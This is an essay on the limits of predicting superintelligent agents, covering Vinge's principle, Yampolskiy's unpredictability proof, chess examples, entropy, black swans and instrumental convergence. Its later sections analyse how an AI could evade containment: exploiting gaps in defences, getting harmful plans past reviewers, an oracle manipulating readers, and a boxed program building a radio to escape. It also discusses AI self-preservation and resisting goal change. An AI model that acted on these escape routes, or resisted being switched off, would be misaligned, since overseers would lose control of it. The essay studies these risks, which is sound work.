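# Whether a superintelligence could pose threats no one foresaw, and what limits the prediction of very capable agents

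## What is claimed, and what "predictable" means

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that outperforms humans at almost all cognitive tasks. People have disputed for decades whether anyone could predict what such an agent would do. This matters for safety because most precautions depend on a forecast. For example, an engineer fits a lock or an alarm where they expect trouble.

The argument for danger is that a superintelligence would find strategies no human can foresee. People can build specific defences only against what they foresee, so it could harm them in ways they had never guarded against. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, concludes on this basis that people can make AI safer but never completely safe.

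The mutual-prediction counterargument is based on the fact that capable agents also forecast one another. An agent that can work out what its rivals will do has already planned for it. If every agent does the same, then on this view none of them can surprise the others.

Whether these two arguments even conflict depends on what each side means by "predict".

### Agents, goals and strategies

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the standard agent as a system that repeatedly observes, learns, models the consequences of its possible actions, acts, and observes the results. Its goal is the outcome its choices steer towards. Its world model is its internal representation of how its actions affect its surroundings. In the simplest case, the agent estimates, for each available action X, the probability P(Y|X) that the goal Y will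 follow, and takes the action with the highest probability. A strategy is a multi-step plan that specifies what the agent will do in each situation it may meet. None of this requires feelings or wishes, so a chess program has a goal in this sense.

IEEE's *Hyper intelligence* gives a widely cited definition on which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all" domains of interest. This excludes systems that beat people only at a limited set of tasks, such as chess programs. Arbital compares chess and Go programs to bees and beavers. A bee can make a hive and a beaver can make a dam, but neither can study the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure.

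At some tasks, no one can do better than a competent human. For example, two careful players of tic-tac-toe always draw. Arbital's *Superintelligent* therefore requires that the system be either better than all humans by a significant margin or at least optimal, meaning that no better performance is possible.

### Four things a forecaster might predict

Action prediction means trying to say which step an agent will take next. A more modest forecaster gives only the probability of each possible step. Outcome prediction concerns the result of the steps, such as who wins a game. A forecaster may also try to list the kinds of harm the agent could do, without saying which of them will happen or when.

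Suppose two people bet one pound on each of a thousand tosses of a fair coin. Neither can call the next toss correctly more than half the time in the long run, but both know the probabilities exactly. They also know that the chance of heads coming up between 450 and 550 times is above 99 per cent, and that neither of them can lose more than a thousand pounds. So the action forecast is as bad as it could be, while the other three are good.

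Suppose an amateur is playing chess against Stockfish 17, a program far stronger than any human player. The position is roughly level, and it is Stockfish's turn, with 32 legal moves. The amateur cannot predict which one it will play. Unlike the gambler, the amateur also cannot give good probabilities for the moves, because that would take more knowledge of chess than the amateur has. But the amateur can predict with great confidence that Stockfish will win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book on AI risk, also uses Stockfish to make this point.

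This can look paradoxical, because the rules of chess are public and the result follows from the moves. According to that page, the rules create an enormous structure of possible games that neither the amateur nor Stockfish can survey in full, but the stronger player knows more of it. A move that surprises the amateur is therefore evidence that the amateur missed some fact about chess, and it usually means the amateur's chances are worse than they had thought.

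The amateur can also list the kinds of harm that could follow, which are a lost game and perhaps some rating points. That forecast holds only if the program has no options except chess moves. Arbital's entry on superintelligence gives the same caveat about tic-tac-toe. Within the rules, a superintelligence can do no better than draw against careful play, but in the real world, if it strongly wanted to win, it might sabotage the opponent.

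An observer can also predict an action without understanding its purpose. A spectator who sees the program's chosen move on a screen a second before it appears on the board can predict the move perfectly but may still not know what it is for.

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to say "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals. He adds that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. His proof relies on what others call Vinge's principle, the claim that one cannot exactly predict an agent smarter than oneself. The proof therefore concerns the system's next action, and a further argument is needed to show that the system could cause unforeseen kinds of harm.

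Whether something is predictable also depends on who is forecasting, what they know and how much time they have. According to *More on predicting agents*, a forum post, a predictor with more capacity than the agent it is trying to represent can in principle reach perfect accuracy, while one with less will often be wrong. Speed also matters, because a forecast that arrives after the event is useless. The post adds that an agent may have a decisive advantage if it can predict an opponent that cannot predict it.

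### Calibration, surprise and entropy

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 70 per cent of the events they give a 70 per cent chance should happen. One event cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, so it is hard to check the calibration of anyone who forecasts rare disasters.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which outcomes are more likely. Suppose the amateur gives each of the 32 legal moves in the chess position a probability of 1 in 32. Stockfish will play exactly one of them, so the amateur's probabilities match the frequencies perfectly, even though they require no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. To distinguish this forecaster from a better one, we need to measure how much uncertainty remains.

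The surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave it:

surprise = −log₂ p

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event that was certain has 0 bits of surprise, and heads on a fair coin has 1. An event with a probability of 1 in 32 has 5 bits, because 32 is 2⁵. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. The logarithm also makes the surprises of independent events add up. Five heads in a row, for example, have 1 bit each and 5 bits in total, which matches their combined probability of 1 in 32.

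Entropy is the average surprise that a forecaster should expect before the event, with each possibility weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The amateur is very uncertain about the next move but hardly uncertain about the winner. If the amateur spreads belief evenly over 32 moves, the entropy of the next move is 5 bits. If the amateur is also 99 per cent sure that Stockfish will win, the entropy of the result (a win or not) is only about 0.08 bits. A strong player might narrow the next move to four that seem equally likely, which leaves 2 bits.

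Surprise in this sense does not distinguish noise from cleverness. Each toss of a coin known to be fair has a surprise of 1 bit, but the observer learns nothing about the coin from it. Yampolskiy therefore proposes Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes the forecaster's beliefs. The coin toss has zero Bayesian surprise, while an unexpected move by a strong player can change the amateur's view of the whole position.

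Neither formula helps with a possibility that the forecaster left out. As p approaches zero, −log₂ p grows without limit, so an event that the forecaster ruled out completely has no finite surprise. An event that no one thought of has no p to put into the formula.

### Three grades of "unforeseen"

*Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016) uses roulette to distinguish the reasons people leave out possibilities. A European wheel has 37 pockets, numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel has one more, marked 00. Three gamblers are at an American wheel. The first has only heard of the European kind and never thinks of 00. The second knows both kinds but believes this wheel is European, and so thinks of 00 and dismisses it. The third knows the wheel is American and counts 00 among the 38 possibilities, but cannot say which will come up.

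A roulette wheel with 37 equally likely pockets has an entropy of about 5.21 bits, and one with 38 has about 5.25. A forecaster can therefore have almost the right amount of uncertainty and still leave out the one possibility that matters.

Threats fall into similar grades:

- A threat no one imagined corresponds to the gambler who has never heard of 00.
- A threat people imagined but thought unlikely, or even impossible, corresponds to the gambler who dismissed it.
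- A threat people expected in kind but not in detail corresponds to the gambler who knows the wheel. A bank expects burglars in this way, without knowing the night or the method.

The writer Nassim Taleb made the black swan a byword for the unforeseeable, but Europeans had imagined the bird long before they found one. The Roman poet Juvenal used it as a simile, and Europeans thought it impossible until a party under the Dutch explorer Willem de Vlamingh found black swans in Western Australia in the late seventeenth century. Faulkner and colleagues therefore class it with the possibilities that people had considered and wrongly ruled out.

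Risk analysts classify surprising events a little differently. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguishes events that no one knew of, events that people judged to have a negligible probability, and events that others knew about but the analyst did not. The last type shows that a threat can surprise some people and not others. Offshore Norge's *Black swans*, which Aven contributed to, is guidance for the Norwegian offshore industry and also counts events that people had ignored.

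Aven distinguishes these types because they call for different measures. The bank can buy a better safe to guard against burglars. Someone who has dismissed a threat needs to re-examine the reasons for dismissing it, and someone whose colleagues know of a threat needs to talk to them. People can prepare for a threat that no one has imagined only through general measures, such as keeping reserves or moving slowly enough to notice trouble. The danger argument is most alarming if a superintelligence would produce threats of this last type. It still has some force if the threats are familiar, because knowing about a threat does not by itself prevent it.

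People can also easily misjudge how predictable an event was after it happens. Taleb's definition of a black swan includes people explaining the event afterwards, making it seem predictable. Only a record from before the event can establish what anyone had foreseen.

### From Wiener to Vinge

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early statement of this worry in its modern form in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. According to the line under the article's title, learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers".

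Wiener's evidence was modest and came from checkers programs, which gave numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. The learning versions periodically stopped to work out which weights would best have separated won games from lost ones, then played on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener reported that their tactics could be "quite unforeseen" and that even the weights governing their strategy showed originality.

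He allowed that people might be able to comprehend every element of a machine's behaviour "sooner or later", but he feared they would do so too late, after the machine had finished its task. One of his examples is a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

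He was equally sceptical of the picture of perfectly matched players. He wrote that in a game as complicated as checkers, a player who tries to work out every best reply to every best reply has taken on "an impossible task". Real commanders such as Nelson instead studied their opponents' past record and exploited their limitations.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good moved the discussion from game-playing programs to an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He pointed out that such a machine could design still better machines. In a passage from the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, reproduced in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that once people had created intelligences greater than their own, the world would "pass far beyond our understanding".

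Vinge (1993) gave a fuller statement ten years later in *Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He used "singularity" for a point at which "our old models must be discarded". He thought science fiction writers had been the first to meet the problem, as "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge was extending Wiener's claim about a program's moves to the whole course of events.

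Wiener and Vinge also differed about the source of the difficulty. Wiener's problem is mostly one of speed, so an observer with enough time could in principle catch up. Vinge called a mind like a human one but much faster "weakly superhuman", and thought that many speculations about superintelligence went no further than this. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human one in quality. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If Vinge is right about strong superhumanity, extra time might not help. He still made forecasts about the approach to the singularity. He expected automation to replace increasingly high-level jobs, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

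Objections soon followed. In a contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated unpredictability as a separate claim, which could be false even if superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast. He called it a very strong claim, because it implies that we can know nothing about the world after the singularity, and so would have no reason to try to steer events towards a good result. He expected that if several independent agents were competing, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. This early argument resembles the mutual-prediction counterargument but is much more limited, since Bostrom spoke only of "some aspects" of behaviour and doubted that there would be several competitors. In a message among the *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), the programmer Hal Finney wrote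 that people might be like ants compared with such minds, but that ants successfully predict some of the things humans do.

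## Foreseeing results without foreseeing moves

Finney's comparison with ants raises the question of what a weaker mind would fail to predict. One answer, Vinge's principle, is that it can't predict the stronger mind's exact moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this to domains too complicated for perfect play. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves, so its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves unaided. The principle's name comes from Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, a rule about fiction that authors cannot write realistic characters much smarter than themselves.

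AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain "rich" if it meets this condition. It says a domain can be rich because there are too many possible strategies for anyone to find the best one, as in chess, or because its known workings set no firm limit on what someone could achieve, as in geopolitics. If people keep discovering better strategies in a domain, it must be rich.

Richness depends on who is playing and what help they have. Programs have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so a beginner with the resulting tables can look up the best moves in those positions.

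Perfect play can be hard to predict. All nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe lead to a draw if both sides then play well, so a perfect player could start anywhere. An observer who understands the game completely could still have about 3.2 bits of uncertainty about the first move. This uncertainty is harmless because none of the nine moves lets the player win against careful play.

### Yampolskiy's proof

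Yampolskiy's proof works by contradiction, which means that it assumes the opposite of its conclusion and shows that this leads to an absurdity. Yampolskiy argues as follows:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. That makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
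5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof applies only to a person who predicts every decision exactly. If that is impossible, the person must get at least one decision wrong but might still predict many others. When Stockfish has only one legal move, for example, a beginner can predict it with certainty. Suppose a forecaster is right about 95 per cent of a program's moves, and the errors are independent. The forecaster would predict every move of a 40-move game only about one time in eight. The proof doesn't rule out such a forecaster, who would be extremely good. It also doesn't rule out forecasts that only give probabilities, as Yampolskiy accepts.

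The claim that the person could make the same decisions assumes that the predictions arrive in time. In a comment on Arbital's entry, a reader asks whether someone could work through Deep Blue's computations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. A person who checked one position per second without resting would need more than six years to reproduce one second of this search and over a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of it, so even correct predictions would come far too late to use.

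Whether this patient person is "as smart" as Deep Blue depends on whether speed counts. If only the quality of the final choice counts, the person is as good at chess as Deep Blue, and Deep Blue was never smarter. If speed also counts, the person can make the same decisions without being as smart, and the proof fails at that step. The reader concluded that the principle applies to such programs only under time constraints, which usually exist in practice.

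A forecaster could also run a copy of the agent. Someone running the same version of Stockfish with the same settings on a second computer could predict most of its moves without being good at chess. Arbital's entry allows for this when it says that the programmers cannot predict the moves "without machine aid". Computability theory limits what anyone can prove about programs in general, but someone can still run a particular program for a fixed number of steps. A copy of a superintelligence would need the same inputs and random numbers as the original. It would also be a superintelligence, so the forecaster would have to be able to run it safely.

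The proof's definition of superintelligence is also slightly too strong. A superintelligence outperforms people at almost all tasks, so a person could predict it without contradiction at a task where it is no better than a person. The proof therefore supports the narrower claim that an unaided person cannot exactly predict every decision of a superintelligence in a rich domain before it acts.

Yampolskiy also offers a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. This does not follow from the proof, and chess problems are a counterexample. According to *Instrumental convergence*, two very powerful chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem the same way, if it is one humans can solve, because weak engines have individual quirks. A person who has found the solution can therefore predict a strong engine more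 easily than a weak one.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Vingean uncertainty is the state of someone who, like the amateur facing Stockfish, is unsure of a stronger agent's actions but confident of their result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* says that as a program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next action and more sure of the final outcome.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asked what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Kasparov is better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". The weak player would predict the same move for both, the best one the weak player can find. Believing that Kasparov is better changes only the weak player's prediction of the result, by giving a higher probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

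Yudkowsky also gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a city you do not know. You cannot predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To predict this, you need to know that your friend wants to get you there, plans well enough and knows the city, but you do not need to know where in the city you are starting from.

One commenter replied that you can foresee the results of any control system without foreseeing its actions. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The comparison is fair and removes some of the mystery, though the prediction fails if the heater is too weak to keep the room warm. But someone who knew the weather and the number of people could predict the heating, whereas a chess player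 can see the whole position and still be unable to predict the program's move, because they don't know the consequences of each option.

Yudkowsky illustrated this difference with an imaginary opponent, which Arbital calls RandomBlue. In each position, you write down the probability that Deep Blue will play each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and can expect to beat RandomBlue.

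An unexpected move is also evidence that the move is good if Deep Blue plays it, but not if RandomBlue does. Suppose your opponent could sacrifice its queen, you think there is a 10 per cent chance that the sacrifice is sound, meaning that it wins by force, and you know that Deep Blue will play it if it is sound and not otherwise. You must then think there is a 10 per cent chance that Deep Blue will play it. RandomBlue chooses its moves at random according to your probabilities for Deep Blue, so it will play the sacrifice 10 per cent of the time whether it is sound or not.

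If either opponent plays the sacrifice, its surprise is about 3.3 bits. If the opponent is Deep Blue, you now know that the sacrifice is sound and that you are losing, so the Bayesian surprise is also about 3.3 bits. If it is RandomBlue, you have learned nothing about whether the sacrifice is sound, and there is still a 90 per cent chance that RandomBlue has lost its queen for nothing, so the Bayesian surprise is zero.

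This combination of beliefs is possible only for someone who cannot work out every consequence of what they believe. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves:

P(game) = P(move 1) × P(move 2 | move 1) × P(move 3 | moves 1 and 2) × …

A reasoner with unlimited computing power could calculate this for every possible game and add up the probabilities of the games the program wins. The forecast is the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue in every position, so the total would also be the same if you replied to both in the same way. The reasoner would therefore expect the same result from both. It would also already know whether the queen sacrifice was sound.

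A human cannot do this sum, because there are about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games, according to Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate. So a person's forecast of Deep Blue's moves can conflict with their forecast of the result, and they have no practical way to reconcile the two. The forecast of the result is more trustworthy because it rests on better evidence, such as Deep Blue's record and the way it works. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes Deep Blue's programmers as reasoning this way. They could not foresee its games against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible moves, and this justified their belief that it was trying to win and was good at it.

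Another comment on Yudkowsky's essay compares Kasparov to a pinball machine. Nobody can predict the ball's path, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and this does not make gravity intelligent. A reply points out that the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough to predict where the ball will end up, whereas predicting the result of Kasparov's game also requires knowing that he is trying to win.

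### How sure of the result, and how unsure of the move

Chess ratings put a number on confidence in the result. In the Elo system, the expected score of the stronger player is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the two ratings. A win scores 1 and a draw scores a half.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Entropy of the result, if there are no draws |
|---|---|---|
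| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

A grandmaster rated 2,600 is 800 points above a good club player rated 1,800. Draws slightly change the entropy of the result. If the grandmaster wins 98 per cent of the games and draws the rest, the grandmaster's expected score is still 0.99, but the entropy is about 0.14 bits.

The club player is much less certain about the moves. Suppose they can narrow each of the grandmaster's moves down to eight that seem equally likely. Each move then has an entropy of 3 bits, which adds up to 120 bits over a 40-move game. That is about 1,500 times the uncertainty about who will win.

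In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program made by Google DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unusual that some commentators thought it might be a mistake. Its neural network for predicting human moves estimated the probability of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game, and won the match four games to one.

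Lee's only win, in the fourth game, also depended on an unexpected move. DeepMind said AlphaGo had given his move 78 a probability of about 1 in 10,000 as well. So a very unexpected move can be good even when the player losing the match makes it.

Most moves are much easier to predict than these. The AlphaGo team reported in 2016 that its network, which had learned from games between strong amateurs, chose the same move as the human player 57 per cent of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier result from other groups. When the network played without looking ahead, it was weaker than the people whose moves it was predicting. A weaker player can therefore predict a stronger one's exact move more than half the time, at least when it has millions of examples to learn from.

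Predicting moves and playing well are also partly separate skills. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned only by playing against itself, was worse at predicting professional players' moves than a network that had learned from human games, but it was a much stronger player.

Applying this to a superintelligence is difficult for two reasons. First, a chess rating summarises many past games under fixed rules, and no one has a comparable record of contests between people and a superintelligence. Second, the forecaster must know what the agent is trying to achieve. Chess programmers choose the goal themselves, but it is hard to learn what goal a trained AI system has. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever destination it is steering towards, but this forecast is useful only to someone who knows the destination.

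A correct forecast of the outcome may still leave out most of what matters. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and argues that most of them are unsafe. For example, you can be sure that a friend driving you to the airport will get you there without knowing whether the friend will hit a cyclist on the way.

### What Bostrom and Nielsen thought people could predict

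When Bostrom criticised Vinge in 1998, he also made forecasts, several of which Yampolskiy quotes. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought people might predict the future in much more detail by working out what the superintelligence would value, because its advanced technology would let it make the world conform to its values. He expected those values to depend on its creators.

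This would leave fairly few possibilities, one for each value that influential people could plausibly hold at the time. Each value would define what he called an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. He acknowledged that it might still be hard to work out what that world would physically look like. For example, someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure might have no idea what arrangement of matter would do so.

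The argument assumes that the creators give the superintelligence the values they intend. Bostrom accepted that it might end up with other values by accident, but only if someone made a serious mistake. If such mistakes are likely, the list of possible futures becomes much longer, because it must include futures shaped by values nobody chose.

In the same discussion, the physicist Michael Nielsen took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that a useful prediction only has to identify some futures as more probable than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, for example, no one could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely.

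Nielsen suggested starting with what the laws of physics rule out. Relativity makes it very unlikely that any agent could send a signal faster than light. People can also discover new limits without discovering new physics. In 1982 two groups used facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

Predictions based on physical limits are probably the most reliable anyone can make about a superintelligence. However, they offer little reassurance about human safety, because physics allows a great many ways to harm people. Nielsen thought these limits were arguably not the interesting ones, and was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social and political institutions.

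In some areas, physics and engineering together narrow the possibilities further. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses energy as an example. Its author suspects that any technology a superintelligence built to produce or carry energy, even fusion plants or superconducting power lines, would be one people had at least considered.

Knowing what an agent can affect also helps predict its behavior. Yudkowsky notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) that even a novice knows a chess program will not reach out and knock the board over. Such confidence would be misplaced if the agent could use strategies that depend on facts people don't know, a problem called strong uncontainability.

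### Instrumental convergence

Someone who does not know an agent's goal may still predict some of the means it will use. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many goals call for the same means. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the ones Bostrom identified: preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to cure diseases would both benefit from more money, and neither would achieve much if someone switched it off.

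Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty illustrates this with a giant alien machine. An engineer who found superconducting cables in it could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. The engineer could also conclude that intelligent beings had built the machine, with no idea what they wanted.

Some researchers have tried to prove that instrumental convergence holds. A small example shows how one kind of proof works. Suppose an agent must turn left or right. Turning left leads to one outcome, while turning right lets it choose among three others. Its goal ranks the four outcomes without ties, so there are 24 possible rankings. In 18 of them, the best outcome is on the right. Turning right is therefore best for three quarters of these goals, whatever the outcomes are. If turning left means being switched off, staying on is best for three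 quarters of the goals.

This makes the agent only slightly more predictable. A forecaster who knew nothing about the choice would have 1 bit of uncertainty about which way the agent would turn. Knowing that the agent has a three-quarters chance of turning right reduces this to about 0.81 bits. If there were 999 outcomes on the right instead of three, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.01 bits. Both figures assume that every assignment of values is equally likely, but the goals of a real AI system would depend on how people trained it.

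In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine what follows if an agent's desires are random in this way. *The Veto Variable* summarises his result as showing that random desires bias an agent towards particular choices but do not guarantee them. This counts against Yampolskiy's claim that instrumental goals are universal and that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them.

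Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found at least an element of truth in the thesis but doubted how much it helps with prediction, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, if an agent can take control of either a bank or a power station, which one makes it more powerful depends on whether its plans need money or electricity. Tarsney concluded that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that controlled almost everything would have both.

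The strongest recent criticism is Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which addresses the argument that AI systems would seek power and so could cause an existential catastrophe. According to Thorstad, the argument requires a strong version of instrumental convergence, which none of the leading defences establishes. These defences include an informal argument from misaligned goals and a set of mathematical theorems. Thorstad concentrates on a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which generalises the counting used in the example of turning left or right.

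The example gives an agent a reason to stay switched on, which is far from a reason to take power from humanity. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discusses a similar point in its replies to critics. AI systems might want some power without wanting it strongly enough to seek human extinction, just as countries seek power without trying to kill everyone else.

If Thorstad is right, one argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous is weaker, and so is one of the main reasons to think people could predict what it would do. A forecaster who does not know the agent's goal and cannot rely on convergence has little to work with except physical limits and knowledge of what the agent can affect.

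*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes one item on Bostrom's list, arguing that rational agents have no general reason to keep their goals unchanged. Suppose an agent drops its goal at noon and adopts another. It pursues the old goal in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, so it always pursues the goal it has. But an agent that plans ahead might notice in the morning that the change would leave its old goal unfulfilled, which would give it a reason to prevent the change. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether the agent judges the afternoon by the goal it has in the morning.

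This is a question about how the agent makes decisions. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that convergence depends on the AI's goals, its rules of thumb and the way it searches for actions, as well as on the set of possible plans. For example, most plans that would achieve some difficult goal might involve acquiring a lot of money. A forecaster could infer a good deal from this about an agent that searches for the most effective plan, but much less about one that copies what a cautious person would do.

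## Threats that rest on facts no one else knows

A person can fail to predict an agent without being in any danger from it. To get from unpredictability to danger, an argument needs roughly these steps:

1. A superintelligence has aims that conflict with people's aims.
2. It acts in a domain that people understand only in part.
3. In that domain, it can find harmful strategies that people cannot list in advance.
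4. People can prepare specific defences only against strategies on their list.
5. Therefore, their defences will miss some of the strategies it could use.

In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building superintelligence, Aguirre (2025) sums up the argument by asking "how can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?" People often control unpredictable things by limiting what they can affect. A casino cannot predict where a roulette ball will land, but it sets a maximum bet so that it knows the most it can lose on one spin. Anyone making the danger argument has to show that a superintelligence could get around such limits.

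### Why the aims matter most

Most of the danger comes from conflicting aims rather than from unpredictability. AlphaGo's move 37 astonished professional players but harmed nobody, because AlphaGo was only trying to win at Go. A small country that knew the date, route and full plan of an invasion by an army a hundred times the size of its own would probably still lose.

An agent with conflicting aims is more dangerous when its actions are hard to predict. Suppose there are 100 ways into a bank and the bank has blocked 99 of them. A flood that takes one of these routes at random has a 1 per cent chance of getting in, but a burglar who can tell which route is open will get in every time. So a list of threats that is 99 per cent complete protects well against accidents but poorly against an agent that searches for what the list left out.

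Aims can conflict without any hostility. The machine in Wiener's bottle factory was set to make as many bottles as possible, and it bankrupted its owner by doing so. Even an agent with good aims can do unforeseen harm by accident, for example by designing a medicine with a side effect that nobody thought to test for. But such an agent would have no reason to look for gaps in people's defences, so the risk would be more like a natural hazard than a deliberate attack.

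The conclusion also does not imply catastrophe. A strategy that people failed to list might do little damage, or the agent might lack the means to carry it out. A defence against one threat can also stop others. For example, a strong vault protects money even from burglars who enter the building in a way nobody guessed.

### The air conditioner

In the literature on AI alignment, Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. This is usually because the agent is smarter than they are. But an agent that is less capable than people overall could also be uncontainable if it searches among strategies that people find hard to think about. He suggests that most anecdotes about AI algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

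In the strong form, the agent also knows facts that people don't. The standard example, found on the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, is to ask someone from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool a house. They could suggest building the house somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but they would not suggest an air conditioner. Even if they happened to imagine its exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect it to work.

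An air conditioner compresses a gas, which makes it hotter than the air outside. The gas loses heat outdoors and becomes a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve to lower pressure, where it evaporates and becomes cold enough to absorb heat from the room. To see from a blueprint why this cools the house, a person has to know how pressure affects temperature and that electricity can drive the compressor. They could not learn either fact by thinking harder about the blueprint.

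Showing people the strategy therefore distinguishes the two forms. The agent is only weakly uncontainable if they can then see that the strategy would work, and strongly uncontainable if they still don't expect it to work until someone teaches them further facts.

This distinction matters to anyone who hopes to control a superintelligence by reviewing its plans. In the weak case, a reviewer can judge a plan even if they would never have thought of it, but in the strong case they may approve a dangerous plan because it relies on facts they don't know. A tenth-century guard shown the blueprint of an air conditioner would see a harmless box of pipes, and might think the same of a machine that filled the room with poison gas. The guard could reject every plan they did not understand, but would then also reject useful ones like the air conditioner.

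Yudkowsky's version of the example, set in the eleventh century, specifies that nobody runs the machine for the observers or explains it to them. If they could switch it on, they would feel the cold air and believe in it. If they trusted the builder's skill and knew what the builder wanted, they could also predict that the house would become cool, without knowing how. LessWrong treats it as an open question whether a superintelligence could do things that people would not understand even after seeing them, as a chimpanzee does not understand an air conditioner.

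The example also compares two centuries rather than two levels of intelligence. People in the twentieth century were the same species as people in the tenth, but they had inherited a thousand years of experiments. A tenth-century genius would still have had to experiment with gases to learn how they behave. So the example shows how much difference unknown facts can make, but not how fast a superintelligence could discover them. People might notice the equipment if it needed new experiments, but there might be nothing to notice if the facts were already implicit in published data.

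### Closed and open domains

No agent can be strongly uncontainable in every domain. In tic-tac-toe, players can fill the nine squares in only 362,880 orders, and anyone who learns a few rules can cope with all of them. Human psychology is an open domain by comparison. LessWrong's case for expecting strong uncontainability there is that the mind is very complicated, many of its workings are unknown, and the tricks people have already found for exploiting it were often surprising.

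A closed domain can also exist inside an open one. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses some of its computer's transistors as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

Some proposals for containing a superintelligence would confine it to a closed domain. One example is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, perhaps run on an isolated computer. An oracle limited to a single yes or no would have two official options, and people could prepare for both. But if it could write a 1,000-character message using 26 letters and a space, it would have about 10¹⁴³¹, and the domain would then include the psychology of its readers.

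The builders would also have to close any unofficial channel, such as the imagined radio. LessWrong leaves open whether a reasonable level of confidence in having contained such an AI under the best conditions would be nearer to 20 or 80 per cent.

### What people can rule out

The gap between the tenth and twentieth centuries also supports the more general argument that people today are probably ignorant of facts that will later prove extremely useful, just as people in the past were. LessWrong asks why anyone would think theirs is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

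The main reply is that people now understand some domains very well. LessWrong's example is that no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold using ordinary chemical reagents. A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but don't change the number of protons, so they can't remove the extra three. Both this well-tested explanation and centuries of failure by alchemists support the forecast.

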